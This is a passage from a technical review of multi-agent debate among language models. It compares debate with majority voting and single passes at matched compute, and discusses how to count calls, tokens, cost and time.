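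More revision did not help on average. With Qwen, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two exchanges to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. The drop was smaller with Llama, from 69.3% to 67.6%. The design of the exchange mattered more. When a central agent merged the others' replies, accuracy after two exchanges was 65.5% with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama, which was also lower than with a single pass. When each agent saw only some of the others' replies, the results were close to those of the full exchange. Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a mathematical model in which exchanging answers does not change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer.

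### Tuning debate and tuning its rivals

The finding that debate does not reliably beat a vote dates from soon after peer debate was introduced. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare three debate systems with a single agent, a vote and other methods on seven datasets. One of these other methods, Medprompt, combines worked examples, randomized versions of the question and a vote.

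Each system was run in several configurations, and the scores given here are its best. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, Medprompt reached 65%, peer debate 64%, and both the vote and the single agent 60%. No system came first on every benchmark. The vote led on medical questions from MMLU, for example, and the single agent led on GPQA.

A system's best score is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which settings will produce it. Smit and colleagues therefore also tested each system with settings chosen on other datasets of the same kind. With these settings, every system except Multi-Persona beat the single agent on medical questions, and the vote and Medprompt did best. On the non-medical datasets, the single agent beat every system except the vote and Multi-Persona. Settings that worked on one dataset often failed on another.

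Multi-Persona is also the best-known case of debate improving through tuning. Originally, its opposing agent disagrees even when the first agent is right. Smit and colleagues added an instruction to agree with the other agent a stated percentage of the time. On 376 questions from MedQA, raising that percentage improved accuracy by about 15%. Peer debate gained about 5% from a similar instruction, and ChatEval hardly changed. On the full MedQA set, setting the percentage to 90 moved Multi-Persona from the worst system to the best.

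The result shows that a poor default setting can make a debate method look worse than it is. It is weaker evidence that debate beats a vote:

- The 376 questions used to choose the setting are part of the full set used to report the result, and make up about 30% of it.
- On CIAR, 50 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, accuracy was higher when the agents disagreed more. The setting also carried over to GPT-4 but not to the open model Mixtral 8x7B.
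- Smit and colleagues found that prompts made a large difference to the single agent and the vote as well. A fair contest would put the same effort into tuning them.

An opponent that agrees nine times out of ten also has little in common with the adversarial design that Multi-Persona was meant to test.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, respond to the negative results by redesigning debate. They argue that agents who compete produce misleading messages to win, while agents who seek consensus discard useful disagreements too early. Their protocol, ColMAD, instead encourages agents to share informative and truthful messages. It consistently beat earlier debate protocols on tasks such as finding errors, which supports their account of why those protocols fail. But beating another debate method does not show that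 debate is worth using, since the older method may lose to a vote.

### Baselines for mixed rosters

When a method uses several different models, researchers can compare it with the models' average score or with the best model's score, and the choice can decide whether the method appears to help. Zhang and colleagues ran debates in which every response came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Mixed peer debate averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks. They reported this as an improvement over 72.5%, the average of the two models' step-by-step single passes. But their single-pass results for GPT-4o-mini alone average 77.0%, so a user with access to both models would have done slightly better by calling GPT-4o-mini once.

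Mixing models still improved the debate. Peer debate among copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 74.3%, 2.4 points below the mixed version. Neither debate used the step-by-step instruction, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing a debate with the single pass.

The same contrast appears in Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 and two Google models, Gemini Pro and Bard. With worked examples, a discussion among six agents, two from each model, scored 78.7%, which is 6 points above the average member but only 0.1 above Gemini Pro alone. Without worked examples, the discussion scored 2.6 points higher than Gemini Pro alone.

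Even a group's best model is a weak baseline if it gets only one call. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Self-MoA, which takes all its drafts from one model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where scores are win rates, the best of six open models, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 53.1 with a single response. Merging one draft from each of the six models raised the score to 59.1, but merging six drafts from WizardLM alone raised it to 65.7. The same model did the merging in both cases, so only the source of the drafts differed.

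The main comparison in the original mixture-of-agents paper by Wang and colleagues did not settle the matter, because GPT-4o was not one of the models in the mixture and gave only one response per question. Wang and colleagues also tested drafts from a single model, with a different result. Li, Lin and colleagues suspect that this test used a weaker model for the drafts.

They then tried three small models with different strengths: one for general knowledge, one for code and one for mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures of six drafts on a corrected version of MMLU, on CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, and on MATH. The general model did the merging. Accuracies in percent were:

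| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member for the task, single pass | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six drafts from the best member, merged | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On CRUX and MATH, every mixture scored lower than one call to the right specialist model. On MATH, the score fell even when the general model merged only the specialist's drafts, probably because the general model is much weaker at mathematics. When the specialist merged the drafts itself, accuracy was 69.8%, only 0.2 points above one call.

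This baseline assumes that someone knows which model is best for each task, which users may not know. Li, Lin and colleagues therefore also averaged scores across the three benchmarks, as if questions arrived without task labels. Taking all six drafts from the code model, the best one overall, gave 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures did better, by 0.2 and 0.4 points, but a user would have had to know which two to choose. The other 11 did worse.

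Mixing looks more useful when the models are about equally good. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% alone. Merging six drafts from Llama gave 71.3%, six from Qwen 69.0%, and three from each 70.7%. The mixture came within 0.6 points of the best option, and using it didn't require knowing which model was better to sample. Across about 70 mixtures, accuracy rose with both the quality and the diversity of the drafts, and quality mattered more on all three benchmarks. Adding a weaker model to increase diversity can therefore reduce accuracy.

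A debate that outscores its best member should also be compared with a majority vote of the same models. Suppose three models each answer 12 of 15 questions correctly, and no two miss the same question. Each model scores 80%, but at least two are right on every question, so a majority vote scores 100% without any messages. If a debate among these models also scored 100%, its advantage over the best member would come entirely from the choice of models.

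### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined published results according to the baseline behind each one. The audit covers 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those by Choi, Zhang, Smit, Yang, and Tran and Kiela. It sorts baselines into four categories:

- **Category A** is a single pass in which the model takes the most likely token at each step. A win over it could come from the exchange, the extra samples or the extra compute.
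- **Category B** is a combination of at least two independent samples, usually by vote. A win suggests more than the effect of repeated sampling, but the two methods may have used very different amounts of compute.
- **Category C** is a baseline with the same amount of a named resource, or the same upper limit, such as a number of thinking tokens. A win holds for that resource and that budget only.
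- **Category D** is an accuracy-cost curve. Researchers measure the baseline at several levels of spending and compare the method with the curve at the method's own cost.

The categories describe what a study matched, and a later letter does not always mean stronger evidence. For example, a Category B vote can rule out a benefit from debate if it matches debate's accuracy with no more compute.

Five of the nine studies report both a single pass and a vote. They are the three already discussed and two from 2026, one by Jwalapuram and colleagues and one by Ke and colleagues. The table gives the multi-agent methods' average lead in points, which is negative where they were behind.

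| Study | Against a single pass | Against a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Smit and colleagues | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Ke and colleagues | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | −5.8 | −7.3 |

These studies contain 318 cases in which the same multi-agent result can be compared with both a single pass and a vote. The multi-agent method beat the single pass in 123 of them. Of those 123, it also beat the vote in 70 and matched or trailed the vote in 53.

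Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of the 53 wins were too large to put down to chance, even against the single pass. Weak baselines and small test sets both contributed to the apparent success. Because the multi-agent score is the same in both columns, the shift between them measures only how much sampling improves a single model, not how well the agents communicated. Sampling added 3.6 points on average and helped in 64 of 72 combinations of study, model and benchmark.

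Across all comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent methods scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of cases. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against resource-matched ones. The resource-matched comparisons come from only two studies, which used different tasks and systems from the rest, so the smaller deficit does not show that matching resources helps debate.

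The averages also depend on which studies the audit included. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked them by hand and chose the first five without a search protocol. Six of the nine are themselves sceptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 configurations. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a systematic review, covers 141 studies of debate. The 4.2-point deficit therefore can't serve as an estimate of how debate performs across the field.

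Papers that introduce a method may overstate its advantage. Ke and colleagues reported that their method beat its baselines by 8.9 points, but in a later audit it trailed by 2.4. The reversal could be due to weak baselines in the first paper or to different tasks or settings in the audit. Telling these explanations apart would require running both sets of baselines under the same conditions.

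## Counting compute and matching it

In an equal-compute comparison, the same debate can be equivalent to nine independent samples or to eighteen, depending on what the researchers count as compute.

An example debate has three agents and three rounds, with the first answers counted as round one. The question and instructions take 100 tokens, and each answer takes 300. In rounds two and three, each agent rereads the question and instructions, along with the other two agents' latest answers. The debate makes nine calls and generates 2,700 tokens. The agents also read 4,500 tokens, of which 3,600 are one another's answers.

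### Calls and tokens

Calls are the easiest unit to match, because researchers know the number before the experiment starts. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a rough proxy for cost. A call with only a short question as input counts the same as one that also includes several long answers, which favours debate. Counting calls also favours methods that make a few long calls over those that make many short ones.

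Counting generated tokens (completion tokens) accounts for the length of each answer but ignores the compute used to read prompts. By this count, the example debate uses as much compute as a vote over nine samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured how much this omits, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five agents debating for three rounds used 13,250 prompt tokens and 6,321 completion tokens per question, so completions were about a third of the total. Debate scored 1.5 points below voting when the two were matched on total tokens, but 0.2 points above it when they were matched on completion tokens. The choice of unit therefore changed which method scored higher, though both differences are within the margin of error.

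Total tokens include everything the model reads and writes. Counting them favours self-consistency over debate, because debaters also read each other's answers, while each self-consistency sample reads only the question.

Reading other agents' answers is an even greater drawback when it leaves less room for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* studies models that read and write within one fixed window of tokens. With a window of 1,000 tokens, an agent that reads a 100-token question and two 300-token answers has 300 tokens left for its own reasoning, while an independent sample has 900. Exchanging answers then improves the result only if the other answers help more than the lost reasoning hurts. With a window of 8,000 tokens, the agent would have 7,300 tokens left and the independent sample 7,900, so reading would hardly reduce the room for reasoning.

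Tran and Kiela give single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens. Prompts and final answers don't count, so agents can exchange messages without using up the budget, which favours multi-agent systems. But the agents have to share that budget. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent can use them all in one chain of reasoning, while four workers get 250 each, which may be too few to finish a line of thought.

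### Money, time and arithmetic

Money is the most useful unit when a method combines different models, because a token count gives every model's tokens the same weight. In August 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens for GPT-4, but $0.002 per thousand tokens of either kind for GPT-3.5.

Wang and colleagues show the difference with Tree-of-Thoughts, a method in which one model proposes solution steps and another judges which to pursue. With GPT-4 in both roles, the method solved 76% of 100 number puzzles for $159.87. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it solved 72% for $33.53. But money is an inconsistent unit because prices vary between providers and change over time.

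Elapsed time matters to a user who is waiting for an answer. Voting is faster than debate because independent samples can run in parallel, so a vote takes about as long as its slowest sample. In a debate, each new round has to wait for the slowest agent in the previous one. Debate is still faster than a single long chain. One agent would have to write 2,700 tokens in sequence, while three agents writing in parallel need only the time for 900, plus the time to read. None of the nine studies in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit held elapsed time equal.

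Counting floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that the hardware performs, allows compute comparisons between models of different sizes. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, estimate two operations per model parameter for every token the model reads or writes. For a single model, this estimate is proportional to total tokens, so either measure gives the same comparison.

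A model processes a prompt much faster per token than it generates an answer. It processes all the prompt tokens together but generates the answer one token at a time, and the hardware has to load the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore estimate the time for arithmetic and the time for memory transfer in each phase. Because the two happen in parallel, they count only the slower one, then add the times for the two phases. By their figures for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight processors, handling 16 requests at once, generating one token takes as long as processing about 12.5 prompt tokens.

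The result is the total machine time across all calls, so it differs from the time a user waits. It counts little time for processing input text, which favours debate. The formulas leave out the memory traffic for text the model has already processed. That traffic grows with the length of the conversation, so the formulas probably understate the machine time that long debates use.

For the example debate, the units give these results:

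| Unit | Cost of the debate | Independent samples at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 9 | 9 |
| Generated tokens | 2,700 | 9 |
| Machine time, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.54 seconds | 10 |
| Money, with input at half the price of output | the price of 4,950 output tokens | 14 |
| Total tokens | 7,200 | 18 |
| Floating-point operations, same model | about 10¹⁵ | 18 |
| Elapsed time | at least three calls in a row | as many as the hardware can run side by side |

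### The number of samples that cost as much as a debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the 18-sample figure, where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, c the prompt length and ℓ the answer length.

1. One independent sample costs c + ℓ tokens.
2. The debate makes KT calls. Without the other agents' answers, they cost KT(c + ℓ) tokens.
3. In each of the T − 1 rounds after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 answers. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.
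4. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples, k. The answer's share of a sample's tokens, ℓ/(c + ℓ), is r.

The result is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

In the example, r is 300/400, or 0.75. The nine calls use as much compute as nine samples, and reading adds the equivalent of 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.75 = 9 more, for a total of 18.

Some debates instead show each agent every answer from all earlier rounds, including its own. The formula then becomes k = KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r, and the example debate uses as much compute as 29.25 samples. The measured compute of Ferreira and colleagues' debates, which also had three agents and three rounds, was close to this.

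The cost of reading grows quickly with the number of agents. With r at 0.75, the two formulas give:

| Agents | Rounds | Calls | Samples, if agents read only the latest answers | Samples, if agents reread everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 10.5 | 12.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 29.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 45 | 71.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 63 | 99 |

The same reasoning applies to mixture-of-agents. The standard version makes 13 calls, which read 42 drafts in total, so it uses as much compute as 13 + 42r samples, or 44.5 when r is 0.75.

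The formula assumes that agents read one another's complete output, but reasoning models often pass on only the final answer. If each agent generates 1,900 thinking tokens and a 100-token answer, and the others read only the answer, the example debate uses as much compute as 9.6 samples.

Measured counts are safer than the formula, but they can be incomplete. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, the debate used about as much compute as 22 samples. Its completions averaged 421 tokens, and its agents should have read at least 40 of them per question, or about 16,900 tokens. But the log records only 13,250 prompt tokens, including the questions. Unless the last round's answers were much longer than the others, the agents read shortened answers or the log is incomplete. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that such counts can omit cached text.

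### The objection that reading is cheap

A defender of debate can object that counting total tokens gives too much weight to input. If an input token counts half as much as an output token, the example debate is equivalent to 14 samples instead of 18. Measured by machine time, it is equivalent to only 10. As the weight on input approaches zero, the equivalent falls to nine samples, which is the number of calls in the debate.

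Some discounts also help voting. Wang and colleagues note that a provider may charge only once for a prompt when it draws several samples from it. With input at half price, that would raise the number of voting samples from 14 to 16, even if the debate gets the same discount in its first round.

Caching also saves compute. The provider stores its work on the opening part of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt opens with the same text. This helps most when agents reread the full history. In the example, 9 of the 27 answers the agents read are repeats from an earlier round. If rereading those counted as zero, the total would fall from 29.25 samples to 22.5.

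No single discount is right for every provider, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends reporting the raw token counts and the weights alongside any weighted total. Researchers can also test both ends of the range. If the example debate beats votes over both 9 and 18 samples, its advantage holds for every unit in the table except elapsed time. If it fails to beat the vote over 9 samples, researchers cannot show a gain from the exchange using any of these units.

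### The directional rule

No experiment can match every resource exactly, but the comparison only has to be unequal in the right direction. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this as a rule with two parts:

- To claim a gain for debate, researchers need a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource.
- To rule out a gain, they need a baseline that used no more of it and scored at least as well.

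Researchers should choose the resource before they see the results.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the rule with invented numbers. A debate among three agents over two rounds scores 70% and uses 3,600 tokens, while a vote over three samples scores 68% and uses 1,500. The debate's higher score does not show that debate beats voting at equal compute, because the vote used less than half as many tokens. If the vote had scored 70% with its 1,500 tokens, that would have ruled out an advantage for debate. Voting is estimated to reach 72% with 3,600 tokens, which also rules out an advantage.

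Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote over the debaters' first answers. The vote never uses more compute than the debate, because the debate includes generating those answers. If the debate scores no higher than the vote, that rules out a gain at equal compute, whatever unit compute is counted in. A higher score doesn't establish a gain, because the debate's extra compute might explain it.

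In the audit of 516 multi-agent configurations, a baseline matched or beat the multi-agent system in 356 cases while using no more of a known resource or working under the same upper limit. The multi-agent system did better in 51 cases under an equal limit or while using fewer resources. The other 109 are undetermined because the system beat only baselines that used fewer resources, or because the study did not report resource use.

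A baseline that uses more compute can also be weaker. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 40% of the time. A majority vote over three samples is right 35% of the time, and a vote over nine only 27%. Wang and colleagues saw this decline on questions whose most common answer was wrong. A debate should therefore have to beat the best score that voting reaches with the same compute or less.

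### Accuracy-cost curves

Researchers can find that best score from an accuracy-cost curve. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 samples per question and calculated the accuracy of voting with each number of samples from 1 to 16. The debate used about as much compute as 22 samples, so the first estimate of its deficit was based on the assumption that voting would not improve beyond 16. Eight more samples per question extended the curve past the debate's compute, and the deficit grew from 1.5 points to 2.6.

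Wang and colleagues also drew curves for debate, using 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens and plotted accuracy against both. Their debates had six agents and three rounds, or 18 calls. For the first six calls, debate and self-consistency follow the same curve, because the first round of a debate is six independent answers. After that, debate gained less accuracy per call than self-consistency and used more tokens per call. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the agents' answers became more alike from round to round. The two methods used nearly the same number of calls, 18 for debate and 20 for self-consistency, but differed much more in tokens.

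A comparison at only one level of spending can mislead because the order of the methods may change. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with debate at six limits on thinking tokens. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the accuracies in percent were:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | +8.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | −1.0 |
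| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | −3.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | −1.8 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | −0.6 |

Debate would look far better in an experiment at 100 tokens, clearly worse at 1,000, and little different at 10,000. Tran and Kiela give little weight to the 100-token result because that is too few tokens for useful reasoning.

Debate settings also matter, because the same budget can go toward more agents or more rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues tested 34 configurations of debate, mixture-of-agents, self-consistency and self-refinement. They identified the Pareto front, the configurations that no other configuration beats on both accuracy and cost. On MMLU-Pro, debate improved with up to four agents but not with extra rounds, so a comparison that used two agents and many rounds would have underrated debate.

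Each accuracy in this study comes from 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the best of the many configurations tried may have scored highest partly by luck. The main comparison also takes each method's best score within a range of compute budgets, up to about 20 times that of a single pass. The best vote used ten samples, while the best mixture-of-agents made 16 calls, 11 of which also had drafts in their input. Their compute was therefore not exactly matched, though Wunderlich and colleagues report that voting had stopped improving by about ten samples.

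### Budgets that models do not spend

Models may use fewer tokens than their budget allows. Tran and Kiela set an upper limit on thinking tokens but no minimum. With a limit of 10,000 on the FRAMES benchmark, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 tokens as a single agent, 4,061 in a debate, and 5,571 in an ensemble, where several workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer. With a limit of 100, all three used about 100. Token use was therefore nearly equal at small limits and very unequal at large ones. Under the directional rule, a single agent that does as well as the ensemble at the largest limit still rules out a gain from the ensemble, because the single agent used fewer tokens. A higher score for the ensemble would not establish a gain, because its extra tokens could explain the difference.

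The problem is worse with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, because researchers can't be sure how much the models used. Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide, not a hard limit. Tran and Kiela compared the budget they requested with the number of thinking tokens that Google's interface reported. They also estimated the length of the visible reasoning from its word count. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the averages per question were:

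| Requested budget | Single agent, reported | Single agent, visible | Chain of agents, reported | Chain of agents, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 177 | 84 | 670 |
| 1,000 | 637 | 354 | 599 | 721 |
| 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 | 1,681 | 977 |

At a budget of 10,000, the reported counts for the two methods are about equal, but the chain of agents produced 2.7 times as much visible reasoning. Tran and Kiela consider the reported counts inflated at high budgets, possibly because they include steps that the interface does not show. If so, the reported count could be closer than the visible text to the true amount of compute. But hidden steps can't explain the first row, where the visible text is up to eight times as long as the reported count, so neither number is a reliable measure of compute.

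Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes exceeded its budget. With a requested budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, the interface reported 84 thinking tokens for the single agent and 317 for debate. Each model has a minimum budget, which may explain the excess if it applies to every call. Debate scored 64.9% and the single agent 36.8%. This 28.1-point gap is the largest of the eight that average to debate's 8-point lead at 100 tokens. For the two open models, whose token use matched the limit, the average lead was only 2.2 points. Much of debate's lead at the smallest budget may therefore come from extra compute.

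Tran and Kiela compared methods at the same requested budget, the only amount researchers can set. They also asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a budget of 10,000 tokens, this raised the reported thinking tokens from 1,687 to 3,000 and accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%. Either the single agent had been leaving useful compute unused, or the instruction itself helped.

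Where token counts are reliable, researchers can match methods on the tokens they actually used. Methods with the same average can still use different amounts on individual questions, because a debate that stops once the agents agree uses more tokens on hard questions than on easy ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests matching each question separately, by adding samples to the vote until it has used as many tokens as the debate did.

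### The cost of finding a design

Researchers often try several debate designs and report only the cost of running the best one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated such a search among designs that were all exactly as good as the baseline. Each search used 100 questions to choose a design and 250 new ones to test it. With 20 candidates, the winner scored 6.9 points better on the first set than on the second. Researchers would have wrongly declared a gain in 24.6% of the simulations if they relied on the first set, compared with 2.0% if they used the second.

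Testing the chosen design on new questions removes the false gains, but the search for that design still uses tokens. With 20 candidates, the search used almost five times as many tokens as the final test. This matters less the more often people use the design, because the search happens only once and its tokens are spread over more questions. To treat the baseline equally, researchers can use the same number of tokens to find a better prompt for the single agent or a better way to combine its samples.

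## Results of comparisons at equal compute

In most comparisons at equal compute, debate performs about the same as its baseline or slightly worse. The main exception is a study by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which debate and mixture-of-agents outperformed voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) reports mixed results and examines which questions are worth debating.

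| Study | What the methods shared | Baseline | Questions | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Limit of 1,000 thinking tokens | Single agent | FRAMES, MuSiQue | −3.0 |
| Tran and Kiela | Limit of 10,000 thinking tokens | Single agent | FRAMES, MuSiQue | −0.6 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Nine calls | Vote | Four benchmarks | −0.4 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | Vote | MMLU-Pro | −1.5 |
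| Yang and colleagues | Limit of 16 calls | Vote | MATH-500 | −1.4 to +0.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Limit of 16 calls | Vote | AIME | −3.4 to +2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Limit of 960 generated tokens | Vote | MuSiQue | −2.0 and +3.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Limit of 960 generated tokens | Vote | GSM8K | −22.6 and +4.6 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Machine time, roughly | Vote | MMLU-Pro | +1.3 |

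Where a row has two figures or a range, the results differ by model.

### Limits on thinking tokens

In the debates run by Tran and Kiela, two agents first answer separately. Each then criticizes the other's answer and proposes a better one, and another model call picks the final answer. The agents share their answers but not the reasoning behind them, so they exchange less information than the agents in the debates of Du and colleagues.

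Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, debate led at a limit of 100 thinking tokens, trailed at 1,000 and nearly caught up at 10,000. The near-tie at 10,000 hides a split between models:

| Model and benchmark | Debate's lead at 1,000 | Debate's lead at 10,000 | Debate's thinking tokens at 10,000, relative to the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, FRAMES | −2.4 | −2.3 | 3.1 times |
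| Qwen3-30B, MuSiQue | −3.6 | −2.7 | 3.1 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, FRAMES | −5.1 | −1.2 | 2.6 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, MuSiQue | −9.2 | −5.7 | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | −2.4 | +1.7 | 2.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MuSiQue | −0.3 | +1.6 | 2.6 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | −4.2 | +0.5 | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | +3.1 | +3.0 | 4.3 times |

With the two open models, debate used about three times as much thinking at the higher limit and still scored lower, which rules out a gain from debate in those four cases. With the Gemini models, debate scored higher, but its extra thinking could account for the lead.

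Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the plain single agent at every token limit, by 3.0 to 5.1 points at limits of 500 and above. Whether debate used less compute at the 500 and 1,000 limits depends on how tokens are counted. Google's interface reported fewer thinking tokens for debate than for the single agent, with 310 against 442 at the 500 limit and 661 against 816 at the 1,000 limit. But debate's visible reasoning was longer, at about 550 tokens against 320 at the 500 limit and 760 against 390 at the 1,000 limit.

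A better prompt for the single agent closes part of the gap. When Tran and Kiela told a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, debate's lead ranged from −0.1 to +3.0 points at the same five limits. The published error margins are little help in judging the remaining gap. The interval for debate at 10,000 tokens, 46.1% to 47.7%, excludes the reported score of 45.8%. Other intervals are only one point wide, but with 1,175 questions they should extend nearly 3 points in each direction.

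Tran and Kiela's ensemble averaged 33.3% at 1,000 tokens and 42.0% at 10,000, where it matched debate. Its workers never read one another's answers, so a multi-agent method can catch up with the single agent at high token limits without its agents communicating.

Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions in which a single agent loses its advantage. Their experiment tested a prediction from information theory that messages between agents help only when a single agent uses its own context poorly. They had Qwen3-30B reason about MuSiQue questions within 1,000 tokens, corrupted the text of that reasoning, and made the model answer from the corrupted version. They did the same with the chain of agents, which they used here instead of debate.

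Without corruption, the single agent scored 26.0% and the chain 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning, the single agent fell to 20.0% while the chain scored 22.5%. Masking 70% of the words also put the chain ahead, 23.1% to 22.0%. The single agent kept its lead when the researchers corrupted only 30% of the text or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences. The chain may hold up better under heavy corruption because each worker receives the original question again and the finished output of earlier workers. The experiment corrupted only the model's own reasoning, so it doesn't show how either method performs with long or confusing source documents.

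### Votes with as many calls or tokens

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with a vote at nine calls each. Averaged over their 23 models, accuracies in percent were:

| Questions | Single agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
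| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate improved on a single agent by up to 6.6 points, but the vote matched or exceeded nearly all of these gains. The vote's 2.3-point lead on CommonsenseQA is too large to attribute to chance. On GPQA Diamond the difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +1.0. The vote used less than a third of debate's total tokens, so matching the methods on tokens instead of calls would strengthen the case against debate.

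On the biographies, the reference articles supported 64.6% of the checkable claims from nine independent drafts and 55.6% of those from debate's three drafts. This gap is harder to interpret because the scorers pooled the claims for each method, and a single bad draft affects a pool of nine less than a pool of three.

Using different models did not make debate more accurate than voting on average. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and the vote 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points (interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the gap was 0.93 points. Debate was more accurate than the vote in 83 of the 320 combinations of team and benchmark. Weighting each model's votes by its accuracy when working alone widened the gap to 1.35 points, including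 on questions not used to set the weights.

Debate between five agents drawn from four models tied with votes over 15 samples. Across 20 combinations of team type and benchmark, debate clearly lost five times and clearly won once, by 2.8 points on MMLU with a type of team that included its weakest model twice. One false positive would be unsurprising among 20 intervals at the 95% level, so that win may be due to chance.

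Yang and colleagues gave each method up to 16 calls and used harder mathematics. AIME is an American competition for high-school students, and the study used 60 of its problems, from 2024 and 2025. The accuracies below, in percent, are for votes over 16 samples and for debates with eight agents and two rounds:

| Model | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, debate | AIME, vote | AIME, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
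| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful on very hard problems, especially with small models. The AIME results fit that conclusion but depend on very few problems. With debate, the smallest model doubled its score from an average of 1.3 problems out of 60 to 2.7. GPT-4o solved two fewer problems with debate, in a single run.

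The number of rounds had a larger and more consistent effect. On MATH-500, every model in the table did best with eight agents and two rounds, worse with four agents and four rounds, and worst with two agents and eight rounds. For the 1.5B model, the scores were 59.1%, 52.9% and 51.5%. Debate's score was thus closest to the vote's with the most agents and fewest rounds, the setup most similar to voting. Wunderlich and colleagues also got their best debate scores with two rounds.

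The study also tested prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On these prompts, debate among copies of one model produced harmful answers more often than a single direct response did, but less often than self-refinement. Debate among different models gradually reduced the rate of harmful answers because agents adopted safe responses from one another.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment with Llama 3.1 8B is the most direct test at equal total tokens. Debate scored 56.7% with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with 13,982. The interval for the difference runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, which excludes a large advantage for debate but not one as small as the 1.3 points that Wunderlich and colleagues reported. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting at the same number of tokens, with an interval from 2.8 to 11.8.

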